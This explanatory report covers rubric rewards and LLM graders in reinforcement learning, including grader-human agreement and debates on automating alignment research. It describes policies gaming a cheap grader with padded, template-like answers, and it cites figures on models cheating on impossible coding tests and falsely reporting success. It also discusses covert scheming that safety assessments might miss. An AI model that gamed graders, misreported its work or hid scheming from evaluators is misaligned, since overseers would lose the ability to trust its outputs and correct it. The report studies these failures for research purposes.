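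A rubric written from the question alone tends to be weak at separating very good answers, because two of them may both meet every criterion. Zhang and colleagues therefore build rubrics by comparing strong answers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric for the question. The researchers use it to score a pool of answers from stronger models, then prompt GPT-4.1 to identify what distinguishes the top two and add that to the rubric. They repeat the cycle with the new top two. For one patient with serious symptoms, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion that urgent imaging is required to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of the answers had stated.

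Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on each version of the rubrics and compared its health answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The trained model won 21.7% of comparisons with the initial rubrics, 26.5% with rubrics refined once using a pair of very good answers, and 34.4% with rubrics refined four times using a more varied pool. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged these comparisons, a deliberate choice to keep the two standards the same. Scores on HealthBench's clinician-written criteria are more independent evidence and rose from 0.300 to 0.351.

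Even the refined rubrics were poor at telling strong answers apart, which is the task that matters most according to the theory. On pairs of strong answers, the initial rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time and the best refined ones 49.2%. Because ties counted as errors, these figures do not show that the rubrics did worse than chance, only that they often failed to pick the better answer. In longer training runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained on the most refined rubrics also declined, but much later.

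### Two graders on the same training run

Yang and colleagues looked for the rise and fall directly in rubric training. They trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on medical and science questions, using about 30 criteria per medical question and rewards from the cheap gpt-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, gpt-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored the policy's answers to a separate set of test questions. Sonnet costs about 20 times as much to run, and its scores never influenced training.

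On HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult health questions, the 8-billion-parameter (8B) model's scores from the training grader and the reference grader both rose at first. The reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training score climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. The reference score fell much more steeply on ResearchQA, a set of questions about academic research, where it was about 22 points below its peak by step 600.

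A consistently stricter reference grader cannot explain these curves, because it would lower the whole curve without making it bend downward. gpt-4o-mini also credited many criteria that Claude rejected, which suggests exploitation. Mahmoud and colleagues had found the same pattern with other graders. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

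### Removing criteria at random

Yang and colleagues' remedy, Rubric Dropout, borrows from a standard technique that switches off random units of a neural network during training so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. At each step, the program removes a random share of the rubric's criteria, always keeping at least three, and computes the reward from the rest:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k\, w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k m_k\, w_k}$$

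Here $m_k$ is 1 if the program keeps criterion $k$ and 0 if it removes it. The list of these values is the mask. The grader still judges the full rubric in one call, so dropout requires no extra grading. Testing always uses all the criteria.

All 16 answers to a question share one mask at each step, so identical answers always get the same score. Separate masks would make GRPO's comparison within the group meaningless. Suppose two identical answers meet criteria A and B but fail C, and all three criteria have equal weight. The first answer would get 1 if it were scored on A and B, while the second would get 0.5 if it were scored on B and C. GRPO would then encourage the first and discourage the second, although they are the same.

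Dropout makes the reward for a narrow advantage less reliable, without changing which answers the full rubric favours on average. For example, one answer might lead its group by 4 points on a single criterion, while another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both leads shrink to 2 points on average, but the first disappears half the time and the second only one time in 16. The policy therefore gets a noisier signal from a trick that satisfies one criterion than from broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

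Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of random removal. If three criteria reward the same behaviour and each is independently removed with a 50% chance, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Otherwise, at least one still rewards that behaviour. For example, in a rubric about nursemaid's elbow, a common childhood injury, three differently worded criteria reward stating that it becomes rarer after age 5. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording before training and removes each group as a unit, so the whole requirement disappears about half the time.

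Neither version of dropout adds anything the rubric lacks. *RubricArmor* objects that remedies that act only during training leave the rubric's defects in place. A developer could instead rewrite the rubric as the policy changes, but would then need new criteria, which dropout does not require.

### Gains by model size

The table gives the reference grader's average score between steps 400 and 600, in per cent, with different shares of the criteria removed.

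| Model size | Medical, none | Medical, 30% | Medical, 50% | Science, none | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout helped in most cases, with the largest gains on science questions. In the 1.7B medical runs, however, removing 50% of the criteria did not improve the score, and the gap between the two graders widened from 50.0 to 52.5 points. Removing more criteria was not always better for the 8B medical model. At 60%, its score fell slightly below that of ordinary training, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

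The medical gains are less certain than they look in the table, because almost every figure comes from a single run. The exception is the 4B medical model with 50% dropout, which Yang and colleagues trained twice. The first run scored 26.2 and the second 23.1, about the same as the 23.2 without dropout. The two runs used the same settings, but their scores differed by as much as the largest medical gain in the table. The 8B science gains of 6 to 7 points are harder to attribute to chance, though nobody repeated those runs.

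The same problem affects Block Dropout. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six combinations of subject and model size. The 2.8-point lead is for the 4B medical model and compares the later run of each method. In the earlier runs, ordinary dropout scored higher, 26.2 to 25.1.

An independent test makes the benefit of ordinary dropout more credible. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, trained a 4B Qwen3 model with a different grader and found that dropout produced late-training gains of 1.3 to 4.2 points on four benchmarks. The largest gain was on GPQA-Diamond, where scores don't depend on a language model's stylistic preferences. Their own method, which groups criteria by the aspect of quality they test and gives each group equal influence, did better than dropout in chat and science and about equally well in medicine.

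### When to stop

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In the 8B science runs, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. When Yang and colleagues extended the 8B runs to two full passes through the training data, the runs with dropout stayed ahead. But dropout barely changed the best score a run reached. On medical questions, the 8B peaks were 31.2% without dropout and 31.5% with 50% dropout.

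Stopping at the peak would have worked better than continuing to train with dropout. The ordinary 8B science run peaked at 67.5%, about 10 points above the late average of the best dropout run. That difference is large even if the highest of about 30 measurements was partly luck. Dropout seems most useful to a developer who cannot tell where the peak is.

Finding the peak requires a trusted reference, and the peak's location can depend on which reference is used. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested a 4B model on physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. The model's score fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps. Yang and colleagues would have continued their medical run to about step 240 if they had relied on their reference grader. The two experiments used different model sizes and training graders,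 so the step counts are not strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough that the choice of reference matters.

The same study also tried a KL penalty, but a penalty strong enough to restore the physician-criteria score kept the policy so close to the untrained model that it also stopped learning the rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the failure to adding up weighted criteria, because an answer can make up for a missed critical decision with easy extras. When criteria from the same rubric were grouped, and an answer earned credit only by meeting every criterion in a group, the final score recovered about a third of the loss. This weakens the claim that developers can only limit the optimisation or vary the score, since a fixed rubric can fail more slowly if the program combines its criteria differently.

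Gao and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both used a model as the reference. Gao and colleagues say that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. The reference in the rubric experiments could also become less accurate as the policy's writing changes, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can rule out only a constant bias. The odd, template-like answers suggest that the decline was real, but its size is less certain. Yang and colleagues did not collect human grades of the same policy's answers at steps 240 and 600, which would have been a direct check.

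## The case that some work cannot be graded by rubric yet

The natural way to check a rubric or its grader is to have people grade the same answers, but this works only if those people grade correctly. On some kinds of work they may keep making the same mistakes, and then neither the rubrics they write nor their spot checks will reveal the problem.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make this argument about alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They examine a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to show that the next, more capable agent is safe. This research produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). They conclude that this estimate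 could be badly wrong even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming.

### Mistakes that the checkers share

The argument depends on a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. On a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, experts reliably agree on whether the result is correct. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, but that alone doesn't make it hard to judge. Hardly anyone can define what makes a picture show a bus, yet people easily recognise one. The first premise is that on some fuzzy tasks human judgement is also systematically flawed. One possible example is judging how much a laboratory honesty test reveals about an agent's behaviour in real use. Researchers can't check their answer by giving a possibly dangerous agent real power and watching what it does.

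Bowkis and colleagues cite the luminiferous aether, the medium that 19th-century physicists widely believed carried light, as evidence that experts can share a mistaken belief. If those physicists had written a rubric for papers on light in 1880, it would probably have given credit for a sound account of the aether. A grader could have applied that rubric perfectly, and a panel of physicists would have confirmed the grader's verdicts.

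The second premise is that a model trained on flawed judgements inherits the flaws. Bowkis and colleagues write about human feedback in general, but this also applies to rubrics because people can only write criteria for faults they know to look for. In one of their examples, a research agent saves a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. A rubric that rewards varied test situations and a clear write-up could give the study full marks. Optimisation then makes matters worse because the loop removes only the faults that the rubric penalises.

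Third, errors that many studies share do not average out. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next agent is not scheming but all rest on the same theory of how agents behave. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the odds are even before anyone reads the papers, and that a reassuring result is three times as likely if the agent is harmless as if it is scheming. Ten independent papers would then raise the odds that it is harmless to $3^{10}$, or 59,049 to 1. Now suppose there is a probability $\varepsilon$ that the shared theory is false, in which case a scheming agent would pass the tests as easily as a harmless one. After $n$ reassuring papers, the odds are

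$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\,3^{-n}}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ten papers give odds of about 10 to 1 that the agent is not scheming, which leaves a 9% chance that it is. A thousand more papers of the same kind would barely change this, because the odds cannot exceed $1/\varepsilon$.

The combined assessment can therefore mislead even when each paper is accurate on its own and nobody meant to deceive. In most fields, later experiments expose such mistakes. Here, a developer might deploy the agent because of the assessment, and the mistake could cause a catastrophe before anyone found it.

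The argument is coherent, but Bowkis and colleagues ran no experiments and do not estimate how often human judgement fails in this way. They cite figures showing that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29%. These figures support only part of the argument. They show that models produce misleading work, but because people caught those cases, they don't show that such work gets past reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, but expect this to change as tasks get harder.

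Splitting a judgement into criteria helps if each smaller judgement is easier than the whole. But some may still be hard to make, such as how relevant an experiment is to the agent being assessed. Adding up weighted scores also ignores assumptions that the results share. If ten criteria each give credit for a reassuring result, the rubric counts ten separate points in the agent's favour even when all ten results depend on one theory.

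### Starting with work that can be checked

Joe Carlsmith's April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is more hopeful. He divides research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, they ask whether a metric improved. In what he calls normal science, they ask fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was informative, but new data or formal proof constrain the answers. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they have little to go on except thinking and arguing. The difficulty of producing the work doesn't affect its category. Relativity, for example, was a great conceptual advance, but it belongs with normal science because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions.

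Carlsmith thinks much of alignment research is normal science. For instance, researchers found that training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave in unrelated ways, and others can repeat or vary that experiment. He would automate this kind of work first, then use it to find better ways of evaluating conceptual research. Agents could run many trials in which the researchers know the right answer but the judges don't. One idea is to withhold recent results in string theory from a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reach those results with the model's help. Another is to plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find ones they had missed.

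Both sides want such experiments. Bowkis and colleagues, who name Carlsmith's work among the inspirations for the plan they criticise, also propose tasks that experts can judge and non-experts cannot. The two sides disagree about how far success on checkable tasks carries over to uncheckable ones. Carlsmith suggests training a model on problems of difficulty 1, testing it on problems of difficulty 2, and treating the result as evidence about difficulty 3, which nobody can grade. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can measure the last step directly. The evidence is good only if the move from 2 to 3 resembles the move from 1 to 2, and whether it does is itself a fuzzy judgement.

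The two positions are closer than they may seem. Carlsmith concedes that a safety case, the argument that a system is safe enough to use, is partly conceptual because someone has to fit different kinds of evidence together. He also warns that developers may not get a second chance after a serious mistake. But he is cautiously optimistic that an AI system able to do alignment research as well as the best humans won't require major conceptual advances, so people could do most of the conceptual work themselves at that stage.

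### Agents with unpublished research questions

Anthropic's automated researchers had a numerical score to improve, but Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents without one. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and asked agents to write their own papers on them. The agents could not look up the answers. The human researchers, who had spent months on the questions, graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

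The first question was whether researchers can separate and control a language model's personality traits by changing its parameters. The second was how to build an alarm that detects, without the correct answers, when a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, further credits for experiments and full web access.

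The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They thought the choice of data and experiments was poorly justified and the writing hard to follow. In the paper on personality traits, the main traits seemed hand-picked. In the other, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, one of the authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The agents handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and the authors found the agents' early hypotheses reasonable. But when those hypotheses failed in small tests, the agents narrowed their claims instead of designing better experiments.

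Automated reviewers did raise these faults. Each agent could send its draft to a separate copy of the model with a NeurIPS review form, and in about fifteen rounds of revision the reviewer never recommended acceptance. It objected that six failed statistics did not prove the agent's general conclusion. But it listed the decisive objections among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight, mostly responding with caveats. A rubric with suitable weights might have directed the agents to the main faults, but to set those weights, someone would first have to know which faults mattered most for that question.

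The study therefore gives only limited support to Bowkis and colleagues, who worry about errors that reviewers miss, because the human reviewers here easily saw that the work was poor. The study also does not show that the automated reviewer could serve as a training grader. As Kirgis and colleagues note, both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally good.

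Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. The team saw most of the same failures when it repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. It did not repeat the experiment with a disguised human-written paper, which would have shown how harshly the graders judge any rival answer to their own question.

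### Rubrics for research plans

The best counterexample comes from an earlier stage of research. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans, using rubrics that language models had extracted from published papers. Llama 4 Maverick picked out up to three insights from each paper and wrote a research goal, 15 criteria and a reference solution for each insight. Claude Sonnet 4 then cut each list of criteria to 10 and selected the best set for each paper. This produced 6,872 machine learning research goals for training, and no human wrote any of the criteria.

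One goal was to improve the instructions that tell language models how to use software tools. About half the criteria in its rubric repeated requirements in the goal, such as full automation. The rest covered things the goal had not mentioned, such as whether the plan would explore a wide range of situations and stop revising once the instructions had settled. Criteria like these can capture some of the researchers' unwritten judgement. But one criterion required a trial-and-error method, so the rubric could penalise a good plan that used a different method from the published one.

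The policy was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and a frozen copy of it served as the grader. Only the grader saw the rubric and the reference solution. It gave credit for a criterion only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, among them that the plan should be specific, well justified and no more costly than necessary. In trials with a smaller policy, Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the full method's plans satisfied 29.7% of the criteria. The figure was about 20% when Goel and colleagues left out either the goal-specific criteria or the guidelines.

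Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 goals, with three experts per goal and 45 minutes per comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons, with a margin of about 5 points. Average ratings rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The experts also considered 84% of the criteria necessary for a good plan, which is direct evidence that automatic extraction can produce sensible rubrics.

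The trained model's plans won 77% of comparisons on meeting the goal's requirements and 73% on soundness, but only 44% on clarity and 36% on feasibility. During training, the frozen grader rated the plans as increasingly efficient, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated them as increasingly inefficient. The grader's instructions included a guideline against needless cost, so the error seems to come from the grader, not from a missing guideline.

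These results are compatible with the rejections in the other study. A plan can be better than one from an untrained model and still fall far short of a publishable paper, and the agents' early ideas had also impressed the experts. The larger gap in the evidence is that nobody carried out the plans. In 73% of comparisons, the experts predicted that the trained model's plan would lead to better results, but the study could not show whether experts tend to overrate plans that look thorough.

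### Later outcomes and independent grades

Rubrics seem more trustworthy in some of these cases than in others, partly because tasks differ in whether a later outcome shows if the grade was right and whether experts agree when they grade separately.

| Work | Can an outcome check the grade? | Do experts agree when grading separately? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong training methods | Yes, known labels do so at once | Matters little |
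| Research plans | Only if someone carries them out | Often not |
| Research papers | Sometimes, through replication or later use | Only partly |
| Safety assessments of a new agent | Not safely before deployment | Not measured in these studies |

For research plans, the three experts were unanimous on only 33 of the 100 goals, and 31 of those verdicts favoured the trained model. If each expert had independently preferred the trained model's plan with 70% probability on every goal, we would expect about 34 unanimous verdicts for it and 3 against, ignoring ties. The actual results are close to this. They support the claim that training improved the plans on average, but give little sign that the experts agreed on which particular plans were better. A jury of three language models also agreed only weakly with the experts' consensus, scoring 0.297 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect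 agreement.

Research papers have a similar problem. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. In their own tests, which they call shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues report one set of scores per paper, so the results can't show whether other experts would have graded the agents' work the same way.

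Later outcomes are a stronger check than expert agreement. If experts disagree but outcomes are available, a developer can find out whose grades predicted success and base the rubric on those. Agreement without outcomes is less reassuring because experts can share a mistaken belief, as physicists once did about the aether. Research plans are good candidates for the outcome check because, at least in machine learning, a team could carry out a random sample of highly and poorly graded plans and see whether the grades predicted the results.

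## Does agreement with human graders show that a grader is valid?

Medical answers and essays seldom have a later outcome to check a score against, so developers usually compare a grader's grades with those people gave the same work. Low agreement is a good reason not to use the grader. High agreement shows that the grader applied the criteria to that sample much as those people did, but it can hide the errors that matter most in training and is weak evidence about answers unlike those in the sample.

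### Percent agreement, kappa and macro-F1

Suppose a physician and a grader each give 100 verdicts on the same answers and criteria.

| | Grader: met | Grader: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician: met | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Physician: not met | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The grader and the physician agree on 88% of the verdicts, less than the 90% a program would reach by marking every criterion as met without reading the answers.

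Cohen's kappa corrects for lucky agreement. Two people who each said "met" at random 90% of the time would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of verdicts. Kappa measures how far the grader gets from that level toward perfect agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.88 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.33$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and the program that always answers "met" gets 0.

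Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts, "met" and "not met". The F1 for a verdict is twice the number of times the physician and the grader both gave it, divided by the physician's count plus the grader's count. For "met" this is 168/180, or 0.93, and for "not met" it is 8/20, or 0.40, so macro-F1 is 0.67. The always-"met" program gets 0.47. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, uses macro-F1 because it gives met and unmet criteria equal weight, even when one is rare.

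The most important number for training is in the second row of the table, where the grader credited six of the ten criteria that the physician marked as failed. None of the three statistics shows whether a grader's errors are mostly false credit or mostly missed credit, and all three count a criterion worth 5 points the same as one worth 1.

A grader can be accurate overall and still miss most cases of a particular fault. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, tested Gemini 3 Flash as a grader on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. It classified the length of the reply correctly 81% of the time, but recognised only 14% of the replies that were too long. That criterion would therefore rarely penalise a policy that learned to pad its answers.

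The same percent agreement can also correspond to very different kappas. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which covers open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, a grader agreed with two human reviewers on 89.5% and 87.0% of 200 verdicts. These percentages are about the same as those in the table above, but the kappas, 0.69 and 0.64, were twice as high because less agreement was expected by chance. The two reviewers agreed with each other on 94.5% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.82. Most of the grader's errors were false credit, which *BLUEX v2* considers preferable to excessive strictness in a benchmark that ranks models. In a training reward, false credit is more dangerous than strictness because the policy can learn to get credit without doing the task.

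### Comparisons with experts

According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), HealthBench's grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, has a macro-F1 of 0.709 against physicians. The physicians gave 60,896 verdicts, 77% of them "met". If the grader marked criteria as met at the same rate, this score would mean that it agreed with physicians on about 79% of verdicts and gave credit for about 45% of the criteria they failed. This conversion is rough because the grader's actual errors may be less balanced.

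Mahmoud and colleagues checked their reference panel against about 3,200 expert verdicts in each of medicine and science, and report macro-F1 scores of 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100 for the three panel members. GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger of their two training graders, scored about 80 in both subjects, while the cheaper GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The two were only four to six points apart, yet GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as much unearned credit during training.

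In another comparison, *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) collected 9,217 physician scores from seven studies covering several kinds of medical work. They gave three leading models the rubrics the physicians had used. The table shows how often physicians agreed with one another on five tasks, and how often the best of the three models agreed with them.

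| Task | Physicians with one another | Best model with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis in *New England Journal of Medicine* case conferences | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Management decisions | 95% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Written reasoning in *New England Journal of Medicine* teaching cases | 77% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Emergency department cases | 88% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| "Landmark" diagnostic cases, scored out of 19 | 67% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

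The last column makes the models look better than they are because it shows only the model that agreed best with physicians on each task. On the landmark cases, GPT-5 agreed with physicians on only 30% of scores and Claude on only 28%. The models also disagreed with one another. Using the same rubric on the same landmark answers, Gemini gave an average score of 74% and Claude gave 57%. No model was consistently harsh. Claude was the strictest of the three on the case conferences but the most lenient on the emergency cases.

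A written rubric therefore doesn't fully define the standard, and physicians seem to share unwritten rules about how to apply the rubric. Buckley and colleagues taught some of these rules to a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, by training it on physicians' scores from 2 to 46 cases per task. Its agreement with physicians rose by 4 to 15 points. Giving it five scored examples in the prompt helped on some tasks and hurt on others. GEPA, the automatic prompt-revision method, was equally inconsistent, and it reduced agreement on management decisions from 72% to 63%.

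The way a developer presents the rubric matters too. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research institute RAND, compared five grader designs on four expert-graded benchmarks. The single-rubric method was the most accurate, cutting the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points. In several cases it matched or beat non-expert humans at less than a thousandth of the cost. Designs that split the judgement into separate criteria did consistently worse. This is more evidence against the idea that narrower questions always make grading easier, and fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that a single overall rating worked better as a reward than separate verdicts.

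*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that graders often agree moderately to strongly with experts, but that agreement depends heavily on the task. The direction of the errors also varies. In *MedRealMM* (2026), which tests answers to real online consultations in China, physicians were more generous than the graders. GPT-5 and the physicians agreed less on criteria for desirable content than on criteria for faults. A developer therefore can't assume that a grader's bias on one task carries over to another.

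### Human disagreement as a ceiling

Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, the HealthBench paper reports agreement of 55% to 75%, both among physicians and between physicians and the grader. Borgohain and Mariathas themselves found that physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Because 77% of all verdicts were "met", chance would produce agreement on about 65% of cases. The observed agreement of 77.5% therefore corresponds to a kappa of a little under 0.4.

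Few of these splits came from unusually strict or lenient physicians. The physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers barely changed the rate of disagreement. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good or bad answers and split over borderline ones. Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality from the same verdicts, which makes some of this pattern inevitable, but a weaker version remained when they left out the verdict they were predicting. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the question more than doubled the odds of a split, while genuine medical uncertainty had no such effect. Clearer questions could reduce disagreement, but only slightly, because these flaws explained about 3% of it.

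Human disagreement limits how often a grader can agree with humans. If every criterion had a correct verdict and each physician independently reached it 85% of the time, two physicians would agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of verdicts, and even a perfect grader would agree with each of them on only 85%. Agreement of 75% may therefore be good on one task and poor on another, depending on how much the humans disagree.

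A grader that agrees with physicians as often as they agree with each other may still be a worse source of reward than a physician. If physicians err independently, their mistakes partly cancel out across a panel, and a policy can't learn to exploit them. A grader that wrongly credits every answer containing a particular phrase could agree with physicians just as often, but it would repeat the mistake thousands of times. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) found graders that agreed with individual physicians almost as often as physicians agreed with each other, but had biases that the overall agreement rate did not reveal.

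For *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations for Japan and had pairs of physicians, drawn from a group of eight, grade the same answers independently. The two physicians in a pair agreed on 75.6% of verdicts overall, with a kappa of 0.51. The main grader agreed more closely with the verdicts the team settled on after review than the physicians did with each other. However, the researchers warn that this agreement measures only how faithfully the grader applies the written criteria, not unforeseen errors, faulty reasoning or safety in real use.

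### Testing whether a grader can replace a person

No fixed level of kappa or macro-F1 is high enough for every task, since human agreement varies so much. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, instead compare the grader with each human in turn. The test needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items.

With three physicians, the test first sets one aside, say Dr A, and treats the other two as the standard. For each verdict, it compares how well the grader and Dr A match those two. Let $\rho^f$ be the share of verdicts on which the grader does at least as well as Dr A, and $\rho^h$ the share on which Dr A does at least as well as the grader. Ties count toward both. The grader beats Dr A if the data show, with statistical significance, that

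$$\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the lower cost of a machine, and Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowd workers. The test then repeats the comparison for the other two physicians, with a correction for multiple comparisons. The grader passes if it beats at least half of the physicians.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt, but results differed within datasets. When models rated photographs of skin lesions, all of them passed on colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A developer who tests a whole rubric at once could miss a similar weakness on one criterion.

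The allowance is also generous when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose each of three physicians marks 10% of the criteria "not met". A program that always answers "met" can do worse than a physician only on the criteria that physician marked "not met", so its score is at most 10 percentage points lower. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 and 100 verdicts, the program would pass. Calderon and colleagues describe an adjustment for unbalanced labels, and anyone who tests a grader on rubrics that most answers satisfy should use it.

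A newer version largely avoids this problem. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) draws a panel of human verdicts for each item, replaces one at random with the grader's, and compares the panel's agreement before and after. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but can handle larger panels. Over many random samples, the grader passes if replacing a person increases disagreement by no more than about 10%. For instance, if alpha is 0.40 among the humans, the grader passes if alpha stays at or above about 0.34. The always-"met" program would normally fail, because its verdicts never distinguish good answers from bad ones.

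The same people need not grade every item, but each item needs at least three human verdicts, which is more than most HealthBench cases have. With a standard prompt, the model passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. When Omar and colleagues took the best of five prompting methods for each combination, the number rose to 95, though some of that gain may come from having five chances to pass.

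Unlike a bare agreement figure, both tests provide a human standard for the same task and a rule for deciding whether the grader meets it. They can't detect a mistake that the humans share, and Omar and colleagues add that a model can pass without reflecting the views of a minority of graders.

### Separating bias from noise

Suppose a grader agrees with physicians on 80% of verdicts. The other 20% could be random slips, a generally lenient standard, or a preference for long answers, and each would have a different effect on training. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, propose a statistical model to separate them. For verdicts of "met" or "not met", it could take this form:

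$$\log\frac{P(\text{met})}{1-P(\text{met})} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{grader}} + \beta_{\text{writer}} + \beta_{\text{grader, writer}} + \gamma_{\text{grader}} \times \text{length}$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds that a grader marks the criterion as met. On the right, $\beta_{\text{grader}}$ is the grader's general leniency and $\beta_{\text{writer}}$ is the quality of the model that wrote the answer. The next term shows whether the grader favours a particular writer, such as a model from its own family, and $\gamma_{\text{grader}}$ measures its preference for longer answers. The analyst fits this statistical model to human and machine verdicts together and gets a range of plausible values for each term, which makes the uncertainty from a small sample visible.

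Dubois and colleagues give an example in which human and machine graders disagreed so much that Krippendorff's alpha was below zero. Agreement rose substantially when the researchers adjusted for each grader's general leniency, because the graders had judged the answers similarly but used different standards. All the paper's examples use simulated data, so they show how the method works but not how common such biases are.

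In reinforcement learning with GRPO, adding a constant to every score has no effect, but a grader's preference for longer answers raises their relative scores and so trains the policy to write them. A grader with slightly lower agreement with human graders may therefore be the better choice if its errors are mostly random or constant.

However, the analyst must think to include a bias in the model, and the sample must contain enough variation to measure it. If none of the sampled answers includes the phrase that a policy later learns to exploit, the fitted model can't reveal the weakness.

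### The older case of automated essay scoring

Testing organisations faced the same questions when they began to score essays by computer. In 2012, Williamson, Xi and Breyer of Educational Testing Service, which runs the GRE, published *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. It set a minimum of 0.70 for both the correlation between human and automated scores and their quadratic-weighted kappa, a version of kappa that counts a two-point disagreement four times as much as a one-point disagreement. Agreement between the machine and humans could be at most 0.10 lower than agreement between two humans. The average human and machine scores could differ by at most 0.15 standard deviations, or 0.10 for subgroups of test-takers. Most rubric graders have been held to less strict and less complete standards.

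An essay scorer can meet such thresholds without understanding the essays. Programs of that period relied heavily on measurable features such as length, vocabulary and grammar. In essays that students write in earnest, these features tend to accompany good arguments, because strong writers usually produce both.

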